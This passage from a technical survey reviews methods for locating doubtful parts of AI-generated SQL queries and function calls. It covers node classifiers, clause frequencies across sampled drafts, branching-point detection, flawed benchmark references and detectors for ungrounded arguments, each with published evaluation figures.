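- whether its name exists in the database and whether an unqualified column name could belong to several tables
- how many letters separate an unknown name from the closest valid one, which helps to catch typos
- whether the two sides of a comparison have compatible data types
- whether the query mixes a total with an ordinary column but has no `GROUP BY`

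The queries came from OmniSQL-7B, an open text-to-SQL model, which answered the 1,534 questions in the BIRD development set. The questions cover 11 databases, and the queries for each database were split into 80% for training and 20% for testing. The comparison score was the average log-probability of the tokens in each node.

| Node type | Share of all nodes | Share wrong | AUROC, classifier | AUROC, log-probability |
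|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nodes | 100% | 13.1% | 0.765 | 0.491 |
| Identifier | 40.1% | 9.7% | 0.639 | 0.514 |
| Column | 15.3% | 8.3% | 0.569 | 0.493 |
| Literal value | 6.0% | 10.4% | 0.696 | 0.424 |
| Table | 5.7% | 4.7% | 0.483 | 0.496 |
| Table alias | 4.9% | 6.6% | 0.615 | 0.542 |

Log-probabilities are useful for ranking whole function calls, but here they were no better than guessing at finding wrong nodes. Gros and Devanbu also found them weak at locating errors in Python programs, with a single-token AUROC of 0.61 for GPT-4o and 0.52 for a smaller open model.

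The classifier's AUROC over all nodes is much higher, at 0.765, but it is lower within each node type listed in the table. It is only 0.569 for column nodes and slightly below chance for table nodes.

### What the pooled figure measures

An AUROC over all nodes can be high even if a method's scores do not separate right columns from wrong ones. Suppose a test set has 100 `JOIN` nodes, of which 40 are wrong, and 100 column nodes, of which 10 are wrong. A method that gives every `JOIN` a 0.4 chance of being wrong and every column a 0.1 chance is perfectly calibrated, but its scores all tie within each type, so the AUROC for each type is 0.5. Over all 200 nodes the AUROC is 0.70, because most of the wrong nodes are joins and most of the correct ones are columns.

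Hasson and Guo's published figures show roughly how much this matters for their results. The five types in their table make up about 72% of all nodes, and about 9% of those nodes are wrong. The overall error rate is 13.1%, so about 24% of the remaining nodes must be wrong. A score based only on whether a node belongs to one of the five types would therefore reach an AUROC of about 0.63. That is 0.13 above guessing, or about half of the classifier's gain.

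The real contribution of node type is probably larger. The classifier receives each node's exact type and its parent's type, and the labelling rules make the labels of some types easy to predict. Step 3 removes most of the blame from containers such as `SELECT` and `WHERE`, so a classifier can learn to label them correct without using the rest of the query.

Knowing that joins go wrong more often than table names could help a person decide what to check first, but not whether the query should use `origin` or `destination`. Both columns exist in the flight table and hold city names, so most of the features would be identical. The user's request for flights *from* Los Angeles distinguishes them, but none of the features that Hasson and Guo describe uses the user's question.

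By contrast, the detector in *Error Detection for Text-to-SQL Semantic Parsing* (Chen, Chen et al., 2023) takes both the question and the query as input. It reached an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.87 on queries from three older systems, compared with 0.67 to 0.79 for the systems' own uncertainty scores. It gives one score for the whole query and was tested on the easier Spider dataset, so the numbers are not directly comparable. But giving a node classifier the question too seems an obvious next step.

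The node classifier also did worse on new databases. Hasson and Guo tested it on three BIRD databases that were not in its training data. They trained one version on the other eight BIRD databases and another on 67,901 queries from 453 databases in SynSQL, a large synthetic dataset.

| Node type | Trained on BIRD | Trained on SynSQL | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nodes | 0.695 | 0.665 | 0.485 |
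| Identifier | 0.504 | 0.561 | 0.486 |
| Column | 0.455 | 0.517 | 0.468 |
| Literal value | 0.589 | 0.579 | 0.512 |
| Table | 0.526 | 0.528 | 0.469 |
| Table alias | 0.514 | 0.677 | 0.425 |

With BIRD training, the AUROC for columns fell to 0.455, which is worse than guessing. On these databases, the SynSQL version did better than the BIRD version for four of the five node types, and an engineer who wants to find the wrong column should probably prefer it. The paper concludes that the SynSQL version was the worst of its three experiments, which is true of the pooled figure.

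Even the figures for a single node type may overstate how well a classifier locates errors. They pool nodes from many queries, so a classifier can score higher by telling hard queries from easy ones. To ask about one part of a query, an agent has to rank the nodes within that query. A better test would measure how often the node containing the error ranks near the top.

Gros and Devanbu saw a similar drop with small classifiers that take a language model's internal states as input. For GPT-4o's programs, one classifier had a token-level AUROC of 0.74 when its training data included all four programming datasets. When they trained it on three datasets and tested it on the fourth, its AUROC fell to between 0.59 and 0.68.

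### When the reference is wrong

The SQL results above all treat the reference query as correct, but it is often wrong. Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, audited 498 examples from the BIRD development set, the same set that Hasson and Guo used. SQL experts found problems in 263 of them, or 52.8%. Some of these problems were in the question or its accompanying background information. In a separate random sample of 100 BIRD examples, 41 needed a change to the reference query itself.

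One affected database covers California schools and is among the three that Hasson and Guo held out for testing. Its `rtype` column distinguishes schools from school districts, so a query about schools should include `rtype = 'S'`. The audit lists five questions whose reference queries omit this condition. If a model correctly adds it, the labelling algorithm finds no match for `rtype` or `'S'` in the reference and marks both as errors.

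Other questions have more than one reasonable answer. In one question about a medical database, "Doctor's diagnosis" could refer to the diagnosis column in either of two tables, and the wording doesn't settle which. The model's choice is labeled correct if it matches the annotator's and wrong otherwise. The column is equally doubtful in both cases, and it is the part of the query that an agent should ask about.

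Labeling mistakes can raise or lower the measured AUROC. Random mistakes pull it towards 0.5, so the classifier may be somewhat better at judging columns than its scores suggest. Consistent mistakes can raise it. For example, Jin and colleagues found 12 questions on which the text-to-SQL agent CHESS had been marked wrong until they corrected the reference query. In five of these, the annotators had left out a `DISTINCT` needed to avoid counting duplicates. A classifier trained on enough references like these could learn that `DISTINCT` is usually an error, which would raise its test score.

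### How bad labels change the risk of refusal

Wrong references also affect decisions about whole queries. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, studied a method that promises to limit wrong answers by refusing uncertain questions. The method takes a set of questions with known labels and chooses a confidence threshold at which no more than about 10% of all questions receive a wrong answer. If new questions are of the same kind, a mathematical guarantee says that the expected share of wrong answers will also be at most 10%. (This counts refused questions in the total, so the share of wrong answers among executed queries is higher.)

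The guarantee depends on what counts as wrong in the labels. The usual test compares the results of the model's query and the reference query on the one database that comes with the benchmark. A stricter test compares them on dozens of variations of that database and accepts the model's query only if the results always match. Liu and colleagues compared these tests on 508 questions from a version of Spider with more realistic wording. Two SQL experts then judged the answers from two of the models without seeing the reference queries or the test results.

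| Model | Wrong answers, usual test | Wrong answers, stricter test | Wrong answers, experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| XiYan-32B | 9.9% | 13.0% | 20.0% |
| Kwai-32B | 9.8% | 20.3% | 17.2% |

All three columns describe the same system with the same threshold. By the usual test, the system stays within its promised limit on wrong answers, but according to the experts it gives as many as twice that limit. The stricter test isn't a safe substitute either, because it counts too few wrong answers for one model and too many for the other.

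Part of the reason is that the stricter test still relies on the reference query. The experts judged that only about 37% of the answers it rejected were wrong, and that 15% to 18% of the answers it accepted were wrong. One question asks for the phone number of a student named Timmothy Ward. The reference searches for `'timmothy'`, but the database stores the name with a capital letter, so the reference returns nothing. A model that writes `'Timmothy'` finds the number and fails the test. Hasson and Guo's algorithm requires text values to match exactly, so it would also mark the correct name as wrong.

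The paper estimates that about 17.5% of the 508 questions have a defective reference query. An AI reviewer examined the 521 answers that passed the usual test but failed the stricter one. It attributed 26% of them to real errors by the models, 37% to questions too vague to determine whether the answer was right, and most of the rest to faulty references or unrealistic test data. Two other SQL experts checked only its judgements about faulty references. They found faulty references in 55% of the questions it had flagged and 20% of those in a comparison group.

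Expert labels are expensive, but they can be consistent. The two experts who judged the models' answers agreed on whether an answer was right or wrong 97.9% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.94. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. The two annotators who assigned error types for *NL2SQL-BUGs* reached a kappa of 0.78. Experts may find it easier to agree that a query is wrong than on what is wrong with it, although the tasks and people were different in these two cases.

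## Locating doubt by comparing several drafts

The node classifier learns from labelled queries, and reliable labels are scarce, but comparing drafts requires no labels. The agent has the model write the same action several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. It then lines up the drafts and looks for the parts where they differ. Semantic entropy turns these differences into one number for the whole action, but an agent can also count them for each part.

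### Ten drafts of the flight call

Suppose a model writes ten drafts of the call for "Book me a flight to Sydney on Friday", with these invented results:

| Argument | Values in the ten drafts | Share with the most common value |
|---|---|---|
| `from` | Melbourne 6, Brisbane 3, Perth 1 | 0.6 |
| `to` | Sydney 10 | 1.0 |
| `date` | 2027-03-26 in 9, 2027-04-02 in 1 | 0.9 |

The agent proposes a call that uses the most common value of each argument. If the draft with the April date also leaves from Melbourne, five of the ten drafts match the proposed call completely. This match rate of 0.5 indicates doubt about the call as a whole, and the counts for each argument show that most of the disagreement is over `from`.

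Drafts of a function call are easy to line up because every argument has a name. If a draft leaves out an optional argument, the agent can record its value as "none". Comparing the drafts can then also reveal doubt about whether the argument belongs in the call.

These shares estimate how often the model writes a value, which may differ from the chance that the value is right. For a short value near the start of a call, a share is only a rough estimate of the token probability. If the model gives `Melbourne` a probability of 0.60, about six drafts in ten will contain it. Drafts provide more information than the token probability when a value can be written in several ways or depends on earlier choices that vary, because the share counts every draft with the same value, whatever its wording or the choices before it.

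### Lining up the clauses of a query

SQL queries have clauses instead of named arguments. In *Calibrating LLMs for Text-to-SQL Parsing by Leveraging Sub-clause Frequencies*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected twenty draft queries for each question. Ten came from *nucleus sampling*, which draws each token at random from the smallest group of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.95. The other ten came from *beam search*, which extends the most likely partial queries at each step (here, 20) and returns the most likely complete ones. The system's answer was the most probable draft.

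A standard parser then split each query into nine kinds of clause or keyword, such as `SELECT`, `FROM`, `WHERE` and `LIMIT`. A clause's *sub-clause frequency* is the share of drafts in which that clause exactly matches the answer's. In one example from Spider, a version of T5 with 3 billion parameters selected the column `shipment_id` instead of `invoice_number`. The wrong `SELECT` clause had a frequency of 0.15, or three drafts in twenty.

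The method also records when a clause is absent. If the answer has no `ORDER BY` but sixteen of the twenty drafts do, the frequency for `ORDER BY` is 0.2, because only four drafts match the answer in omitting it. Comparing drafts can therefore reveal a missing clause, which has no node for a classifier to score.

When queries join two `SELECT` statements with `UNION`, `INTERSECT` or `EXCEPT`, the method pairs up the statements in whichever order gives more matches. This is reasonable for `UNION`, where the order rarely matters. But `EXCEPT` removes the second set of results from the first, so swapping the statements changes the answer, and the method would still count the original and swapped queries as a perfect match.

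### From clause frequencies to one confidence score

Liu and colleagues used the frequencies to improve the confidence score for the whole query. Their starting point was *Platt scaling*, a standard way to calibrate a score *s*:

calibrated score = sigmoid(w₀ + w₁ · logit(s))

Here logit(s) = log(s / (1 − s)) and sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). The weights w₀ and w₁ come from a set of held-out questions for which the correct queries are known. *Multivariate Platt scaling* extends this to several signals:

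calibrated score = sigmoid(w₀ + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₘsₘ)

Suppose the score uses only two signals, the frequencies of the `SELECT` and `WHERE` clauses, with invented weights w₀ = −4 and w₁ = w₂ = 3. If every draft agrees on both clauses, the score is sigmoid(2), or 0.88. If the `SELECT` frequency falls to 0.15 and the `WHERE` frequency stays at 1, the score falls to sigmoid(−0.55), or 0.37.

The full method uses 41 signals. Forty come from the two sampling methods, each of which supplies nine clause frequencies for each of up to two `SELECT` statements, one frequency for the operator that joins them, and the product of these 19 frequencies. The last signal is the log-probability of the query. Liu and colleagues fitted the weights on about 1,000 questions per dataset and tested the method on 2,148 Spider questions and 1,534 BIRD questions.

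| Dataset and model | ECE, uncalibrated | ECE, Platt | ECE, multivariate | AUROC, Platt | AUROC, multivariate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider, T5 3B | 0.163 | 0.062 | 0.026 | 0.720 | 0.779 |
| Spider, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.416 | 0.044 | 0.024 | 0.712 | 0.748 |
| BIRD, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.172 | 0.056 | 0.042 | 0.691 | 0.735 |
| BIRD, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.234 | 0.055 | 0.031 | 0.665 | 0.717 |

Ordinary Platt scaling removes most of the calibration error, but it keeps the queries in the same order and so leaves the AUROC unchanged. Multivariate Platt scaling, which adds the clause frequencies, improves both calibration and AUROC. It also moves scores in the right direction when the two methods disagree. Among the 5% of T5's queries whose scores fell most when the frequencies were added, 42.5% were correct. Ordinary Platt scaling gave these queries an average confidence of 0.68, and the multivariate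 version gave 0.40.

However, these tests cover only the combined score for the whole query. Liu and colleagues did not test whether the clause with the lowest frequency is the one that contains the error. The `SELECT` clause at 0.15 is encouraging, but it is only one example. The comparison with ordinary Platt scaling also does not show how much of the gain comes from splitting queries into clauses, because that baseline uses no extra drafts. A more informative baseline would have scored each query by how many of the twenty drafts match it in full.

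### Doubt in the request and doubt in the output

A clause frequency locates doubt in the output. Dong, Quirk and Lapata (2018), in *Confidence Modeling for Neural Semantic Parsing*, had earlier tried to locate it in the request. They worked with recurrent networks, an older design than today's language models, and distinguished three sources of uncertainty:

- *Model uncertainty* is doubt about the network's own parameters. They ran the network 30 times with random parts switched off and measured how much the probability of the same output varied.
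- *Data uncertainty* arises when a request differs from the training data, for example because it contains unknown words.
- *Input uncertainty* arises when the request is ambiguous. "The flight is at 9 o'clock" could mean morning or evening. One of their measures compared the probabilities of the ten best candidate programs.

A model built from decision trees combined these measures into one confidence score. On a dataset of home and phone automation rules, the score had a rank correlation of 0.63 with output quality, compared with 0.48 for the output's probability alone. On a dataset of Python statements, the figures were 0.79 and 0.69. On both datasets, leaving out the measures of model uncertainty weakened the score the most.

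Dong and colleagues traced doubt back to the request by passing the uncertainty of each output token backwards through the network. At each step, they divided it among the inputs in proportion to how much each had contributed, until every word of the request had a share, with the shares adding up to 1.

Such a result is difficult to check because nobody knows which words really caused the doubt. A substitute test added noise to one word at a time and measured how much the output's probability varied. The two words with the largest shares overlapped with the two words to which the output was most sensitive 61% of the time for the automation rules and 77% for Python. The network's attention weights did worse, at 53% and 64%. But the test measures the network's sensitivity to a word, and a word can strongly affect the output without being unclear.

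Both kinds of location matter for the flight to Sydney. Doubt about the date comes from the word "Friday", which the user could make more precise. The user never mentioned a departure city, so doubt about it doesn't come from any word in the request. A method whose shares must add up to 1 would still assign that doubt to some of the words. When the model supplied a value itself, an agent needs to locate the doubt in the output.

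### When every draft contains the same mistake

Comparing drafts cannot reveal an error that all the drafts share, such as the `year=1882` in the Rodin call that Ye and colleagues examined. A model can also invent the same departure city in every draft.

A majority can be wrong even when the drafts differ. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026) examined 64 cases in which the answer chosen by agreement between drafts differed from the reference answer. Two of its authors classified each case as either a mistake by the model or an ambiguous question to which the model had given another valid answer. Comparing drafts can therefore also miss ambiguity if most drafts interpret the question the same way.

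Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) met an extreme case of this problem in *Reliable Text-to-SQL with Adaptive Abstention*. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to list the tables and columns needed for a query, and its token probabilities were close to 1 whether its choices were right or wrong. They would have learned little from comparing repeated drafts, so they tried to detect the point where a single draft goes wrong.

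They call this a *branching point*. To find branching points in training data, they compared the model's list with the correct list token by token and marked the first difference. They then corrected that token, let the model continue, and marked the next difference, if any. More than 90% of the wrong lists had only one or two branching points, so correcting one or two tokens was usually enough to fix the list.

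The correct list is unknown for new questions, so Chen and colleagues trained a small classifier for each layer of the model to recognize branching points from its hidden states, the numbers the model computes internally while writing each token. On BIRD, the classifiers' average AUROC was about 0.97.

The system then combined the five best classifiers using *conformal prediction*, a method that uses labelled examples to limit how often a prediction is wrong. For each token, a classifier returns "branching point", "not a branching point" or both. The labelled examples are used to set its threshold so that its answer includes the right label at least 90% of the time. A majority vote can miss the right label only if at least half of the classifiers miss it. Since each classifier misses it at most 10% of the time, the vote misses it at most 20% of the time, even if the classifiers' errors are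 related. The system used a variant of this vote with the same guarantee, which assumes that new questions resemble the labelled ones.

On BIRD, the model alone chose exactly the right tables for 79.7% of questions. When the system stopped at every suspected branching point, it answered 68.1% of questions and was right on 98.9% of those. It refused the other 31.9%, but the model would have been right on two out of five of them. Each suspected branching point can be traced to a particular table or column, so the system can ask a person about that choice instead of refusing.

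This approach applies in fewer cases than comparing drafts because it requires labelled examples and access to the model's hidden states, which providers of closed models do not offer. Chen and colleagues also tested it only on the choice of tables and columns, not on the values or conditions in the finished query.

### Parts that change together

One early choice can change several later parts. Suppose half the drafts of a query use an `invoices` table and half use a `shipments` table. The drafts will disagree on the `FROM` clause, and probably on `SELECT` and `WHERE`, because the two tables have different columns. Counting disagreements separately for each clause would show three doubtful clauses, although only the choice of table was difficult. It helps to look for the branching point, which is the earliest choice that went wrong. An agent that has only drafts could group them by table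 first and then compare the other clauses within each group.

The same dependence limits a way to produce drafts with less computation. *Probabilistic Programs of Thought* (2026) generates variants of a program by redrawing selected tokens and keeping the text that follows. This gives the same distribution as writing new drafts if the later tokens do not depend on the redrawn ones. In the flight call, the agent could replace `Melbourne` with `Brisbane` and reasonably keep the destination and date. If the call also had an argument for the departure airport's code, keeping `MEL` would leave the code inconsistent with the city.

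### Drafts that differ only in form

Two drafts can look different and do the same thing. *Code Is More Than Text* (2026) points out that comparing syntax trees is therefore too strict for general programs. In Python, for example, a loop and a more compact expression can be equivalent but have different trees, which makes the model seem uncertain about a correct program. The paper instead compares the steps of several plans that the model writes in ordinary language. Liu and colleagues require clauses to match exactly, so a clause's frequency can also fall when drafts express the same condition in different ways.

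Ignoring too many differences causes the opposite problem. *HepUKE* (2026), a system that writes programs for particle physics analysis, measures how much its drafts disagree on one module and on the program as a whole. Before comparing them, it replaces all text and number values with placeholders. This makes sense for finding structural differences, but in the flight call it would make `from="Melbourne"` and `from="Brisbane"` identical.

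Another approach is to search for an input on which two programs behave differently. *Disproving Program Equivalence with LLMs* (2025) uses a language model to propose such inputs, groups the programs that still appear equivalent, and chooses an answer from the largest group. This raised the share of correct programs from 40.6% to 44.6%. The gain disappeared without a step that filters out false counterexamples, so deciding whether two drafts are the same can itself introduce errors.

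### The cost and precision of drafts

Twenty drafts take much more computation than one. For BIRD, Liu and colleagues needed about 4 hours on one high-end graphics processor with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, or roughly 6 seconds per question. The 70-billion-parameter model took about 18 hours on eight processors, or around 26 seconds per question. Writing the drafts in parallel can shorten the wait, but it doesn't reduce the total computation. If a system already uses beam search, it only needs to add the ten nucleus samples, which take 50% to 70% less processor time than the beam search.

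Neither sampling method was always better. With T5 on Spider, beam search alone gave an AUROC of 0.780, and nucleus sampling gave 0.723. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama on BIRD, nucleus sampling gave 0.720, and beam search gave 0.692. Beam search always returns ten different texts, which may help when a model gives one answer such high probability that random drafts are nearly identical.

Small numbers of drafts also give imprecise frequencies. If the true share of drafts with `Melbourne` is 0.60, the standard error with ten random drafts is about 0.15, so it would not be surprising to find `Melbourne` in anywhere from four to eight of them. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take about 96 drafts.

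### Tests that score each part separately

Three studies from 2026 measured how well a score finds the wrong part of an output. None of them used agreement between drafts as the score, but their results are a baseline for methods that do.

*CAPER* (Ban, Shi and colleagues, 2026) ranked the clauses within each failed query. An agent faces a similar task when it has to choose which part of an action to ask about. Picking a clause at random found the faulty one 25.9% of the time. A general model with 9 billion parameters, prompted to look for the error, ranked the faulty clause first 82.8% of the time. Training the model on clause-by-clause examples raised this to 84.5%.

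The figures are impressive, but every query in the test was known to be wrong, which an agent wouldn't know in advance. The labels are also imperfect, because Ban and colleagues marked the earliest clause that differed from the reference query as the error. They checked that the query still ran after they replaced that clause, but not that it then gave the right answer, so the marked clause could be a harmless difference. The prompted model's result is more convincing than the trained model's, because only the trained model had learned from labels of this kind.

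Goh and Mueller (2026), in *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction*, scored the fields that models filled in when extracting information from documents. Scoring each field separately is useful because a document with an error can still have mostly correct fields. In one test, GPT-5 filled in 97.9% of the fields for personal information correctly, but got every field right in only 46% of the documents. Their method makes five calls to a smaller model, with different instructions for checking the output, and averages the resulting scores for each field. It distinguished wrong fields from correct ones better than asking a model to judge all the fields at once or using a separate call for each field. Goh and Mueller work for Cleanlab, which developed the method.

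In *Getting the Parameters Right*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on a function-calling model's hidden state just before it writes each argument value. The classifier predicted whether the value would be correct with an AUROC of 0.986, compared with 0.914 for the token log-probability. Log-probabilities were no better than guessing at finding wrong SQL nodes, so how well they locate errors depends on the task. The classifier's accuracy also drops when the dataset, model or sampling temperature changes, so each new domain needs its own classifier and labelled examples.

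Yu and colleagues also compared ways to choose a model's own calls as additional training data. After training on calls chosen by majority vote among drafts, models got 48.9% of calls exactly right, on average across five models and seven datasets. Keeping every call led to 53.9%, and choosing with the classifier led to 59.6%. The comparison tested training data, not error detection, but it is a reason not to treat agreement among drafts as proof that a call is right.

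Drafts were more useful when combined with the classifier. For one model without fine-tuning, Yu and colleagues took each argument's value from whichever draft had the highest score for that argument. This raised the share of exactly correct calls by 7.5 percentage points compared with using the model's usual single draft. The method can produce a correct call even when no draft is entirely right, as long as each correct value appears in at least one of them.

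## Arguments the user never specified

Generating more drafts can't supply a fact that the user left out. For example, the user who asked for a flight to Sydney never named a departure city.

### Two kinds of doubt in one call

*Specification uncertainty* is doubt that exists because the user did not say what they want. *Model uncertainty* is doubt about whether the model translated correctly what the user did say. A perfect translator would have no model uncertainty, but would still not know where the flight should leave from. The flight call contains some of each:

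| Argument | Specification uncertainty | Model uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| `from` | Which city is the user leaving from? | Almost none, since a stated city is easy to copy |
| `to` | Sydney in Australia or in Nova Scotia? | Almost none |
| `date` | This Friday or the one after? | Did the model work out Friday's date correctly? |

A better model would reduce model uncertainty, but only more information about what the user wants can reduce specification uncertainty. Statisticians usually divide uncertainty differently, into what more knowledge could remove and what it couldn't. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, cites an argument that this division doesn't hold for agents. Uncertainty about the departure city is irreducible if the agent has to act now, but the agent can remove it by asking the user if it has the chance.

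Lee, Yoon and Lee (2026), in *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values*, use a formula that separates the two:

H(Y | x) = I(Y; C | x) + E[H(Y | x, c)]

Here x is the request, Y is the model's answer and C is a clarification the user might have added. The left side is the entropy of the answers, pooled over all possible clarifications. The first term on the right is the part that clarification removes, and the second is the average entropy that remains. Suppose Melbourne, Brisbane and Perth are equally likely, and the model copies whichever city the clarification mentions. The pooled answers have an entropy of log 3, or 1.10, and none of it remains once the city is known, so all of it comes from the request.

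The result would be the same even if the model wrote Melbourne every time it received the original request, because the calculation varies the request instead of sampling more answers to it. However, the method then divides the first term among the ambiguous phrases in the request, and this request has no phrase about the departure city.

An *ungrounded argument* is a value the model supplied without support from the conversation. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026), in *Actionable Hallucination Detection*, count a value as ungrounded even if it is plausible or correct. `from="Melbourne"` is ungrounded for every user who sends this request, including those who live in Melbourne.

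### Why token scores and drafts can show no doubt

A model can give `Melbourne` a probability of 0.95 just because the route is busy, wherever the user lives. If ten drafts are sampled from the same probabilities, there is about a 60% chance that all ten will contain `Melbourne`. At a probability of 0.99, that chance is about 90%.

Training may make this worse. In *Learning to Ask*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024) blame next-token prediction for models' tendency to make up missing arguments. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh add that developers train models heavily to complete tasks. In the 500 scenarios they examined, the model regularly wrote ungrounded values with confidence above 80% and wrote some grounded values with low confidence. The two sets of scores overlapped so much that no threshold could separate them well.

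Zhao and colleagues compare a value's probability with and without the request, which should work better here. But a request can make a value more likely without supporting it. For example, the word "Sydney" in a request may raise the probability of `Melbourne` simply because many people fly between the two cities.

Sampling does reveal some missing information. Van Buuren (2026), in *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*, asked GPT-4o mini 400 factual questions, ten times each, with and without the passage that contained the answer. Without the passage, the answers to 43.8% of the questions varied, which correctly signalled that something was missing. For 10.2% of the questions, the model gave the same wrong answer nearly every time. Asked what AFC stands for, it answered "Asian Football Confederation", although the missing passage was about American football. (For another 13.5%, it knew the answer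 without the passage, and the rest fitted none of these patterns.)

The share of drafts with the most common answer was a worse guide than entropy. On a subset of questions that the model could answer only with the passage, removing the passage cut accuracy to 5%, but the most common answer still made up 52% of the drafts on average. Sampling is probably less informative for function calls than for question answering, because drafts of a call vary less.

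### How often agents guess

Wang and colleagues asked ten volunteers to write 1,000 requests for 100 real online tools. They then sorted the problematic requests by type:

| Problem | Share of problematic requests |
|---|---|
| Missing key information | 56.0% |
| Wrong information, such as a mistyped password | 17.3% |
| Beyond what the tools can do | 15.3% |
| More than one possible meaning | 11.3% |

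They built a benchmark, Noisy ToolBench, by introducing the same problems into 200 clear requests. For each one they wrote down the question an agent should ask. They also tested a prompt called Ask-when-Needed, which tells the model to check for missing information before it writes a call. On requests with missing information, these are the shares in which models asked the right question:

| Model | Standard prompt | Ask-when-Needed |
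|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 74% | 94% |
| GPT-4o | 52% | 90% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24% | 54% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 22% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 0% | 78% |

The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, asked least under the standard prompt, but they asked most of the time when the prompt was changed. Much of their failure to ask therefore came from default behavior rather than an inability to notice missing arguments. With the new prompt, GPT-4o asked the right question 90% of the time but made the right calls only 58% of the time, up from 48%. An automated system played the user and scored the results, and it agreed with human annotators in 90% of a sample of 50 cases.

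Newer models guess too. Matsnev removed details from half the tasks in two simulated environments, an online shop and a household, and told the agents they could ask for clarification. When prompted for one confidence score per step, GPT-5.1 asked for clarification in only 9% of the incomplete shopping tasks and 26% of the incomplete household tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2 asked in 10% and 90%, respectively. How often agents ask therefore depends heavily on the model and the task.

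### Defaults, half-stated values and emails

Sensible defaults are one reason some arguments are hard to classify as grounded or ungrounded. Suppose a user asks to schedule a meeting with Sarah, and the agent sets the length to 30 minutes. Nothing in the conversation supports that number, so it is ungrounded, but many users would be happy with it. Matsnev's prompt includes a helpful test for such cases, which is whether a real user would be satisfied with any valid option or probably has an unstated preference. Most people would accept a 30-minute default, but hardly anyone would accept a random departure city. An agent therefore shouldn't ask about every ungrounded argument.

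A value can also follow from the context without appearing in it. If the user says "tomorrow" and the agent writes tomorrow's date, Vijayvargiya and Lokesh count the date as grounded. They also treat `JFK` as a paraphrase of "New York". By contrast, *CONFETTI* (Alkhouli, Margatina and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of conversations with tool-using agents, has its judge mark an airport code as made up unless someone in the conversation mentioned it. Neither rule is quite right for New York, which has more than one large airport, because the city's name narrows the choice of airport but doesn't determine it.

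A user may specify only part of an argument. If a user says "2 PM" and the tool requires a full date and time, the agent has to supply the date. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh found that their detector sometimes missed errors in such values, apparently because the stated time made the whole value look supported. A natural remedy would be to split the value into a date and a time before checking it, as a syntax tree splits a query into nodes.

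Finally, a request such as "Send an email about X" requires the agent to write a body containing words the user never said. The detector flagged such emails as ungrounded, although human judges might accept them. It did accept summaries of text that the user had provided. For generated text, the judge in *CONFETTI* instead checks the content. This seems better for emails, because a polite opening needs no support from the conversation, but a meeting time or a promise does.

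### Tracking what the user has said

To train a detector, Vijayvargiya and Lokesh needed many calls with a label for each argument. They had a large language model, Qwen3.5-122B, play a user with a hidden goal, which included the correct tool calls. This simulated user revealed the details gradually and kept a private record of which ones it had given. The record has a 1 for each argument the user has specified and a 0 for each one the user hasn't. The paper's example is the flight to Sydney:

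| After the user says | `from` | `to` | `date` |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I want to fly to Sydney" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "Melbourne", when asked for the departure city | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the agent now books a flight for 26 March, the date is ungrounded, even if 26 March is the date in the hidden goal. The labelling has four steps:

1. If the tool is not part of the user's goal, the label is "wrong tool".
2. Otherwise, software flags every argument in the call that has a 0 in the record.
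3. It removes the flag if the exact value appears anywhere in the user's side of the conversation.
4. Qwen3.5-122B reads the conversation and decides whether each remaining flagged value follows from it.

The initial labels agreed with human judgement 89% of the time. A human annotator then checked and corrected all the labels in the test sets, but not in the training set. The labels do not cover arguments that the agent left out, which occurred in fewer than 0.2% of cases, or formatting errors, such as writing "tomorrow" where the tool needs a date.

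### An adapter that names the argument

The detector, called the Latent Critic, is a *low-rank adapter*, a small set of extra weights added to a language model whose own weights stay fixed. While the original model writes a call, the system also runs the adapted version on the same tokens and discards that version's output. When the call is complete, the system adds a special trigger token, and the adapted version writes a short verdict, such as "ok", "wrong tool" or "ungrounded: date".

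Training penalizes only errors in the trigger token and the verdict, so the adapter doesn't have to learn how to write calls. Removing this restriction reduced detection accuracy by 8%, and removing the trigger token reduced it by 22%. The adapter added 58 milliseconds per call in one test. A separate judge model took 884 milliseconds, and semantic entropy with ten drafts took more than 12 seconds.

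Vijayvargiya and Lokesh compared the Critic with several alternatives on calls written by Qwen3-4B, a small open model. One alternative, the external judge, was a model of similar size trained on the same 16,000 examples to produce the same verdicts from the conversation and the call. Another, the linear probe, was a simple classifier that used the original model's internal states as input. The first test set used new tools from the same source as the training data, and the second came from ToolAlpaca, a different collection with tools in 50 categories. The table shows the AUROC for detecting calls with ungrounded arguments.

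| Method | Same source | ToolAlpaca |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.674 | 0.485 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.639 | 0.460 |
| Classifier that predicts semantic entropy | 0.548 | 0.499 |
| Linear probe | 0.782 | 0.616 |
| External judge | 0.915 | 0.884 |
| Latent Critic | 0.966 | 0.925 |

On ToolAlpaca, the entropy scores were no better than guessing, as expected if the model is confident in the values it makes up. The comparison is slightly uneven because the Critic and the judge were also tested on calls to the wrong tool, which the other tests left out.

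The judge did nearly as well as the Critic without access to internal states, so training on labels that record what the user said seems to account for much of the improvement over entropy. The Critic's advantage is larger when false alarms must be limited. When each detector could wrongly flag up to 10% of grounded calls, the Critic caught 97% of the ungrounded ones and the judge caught 71%. With a limit of 1%, they caught 39% and 28%.

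The Critic also identified exactly the right arguments 83.8% of the time on the first test set, compared with 70.6% for the judge. An agent needs this information to decide what to ask about.

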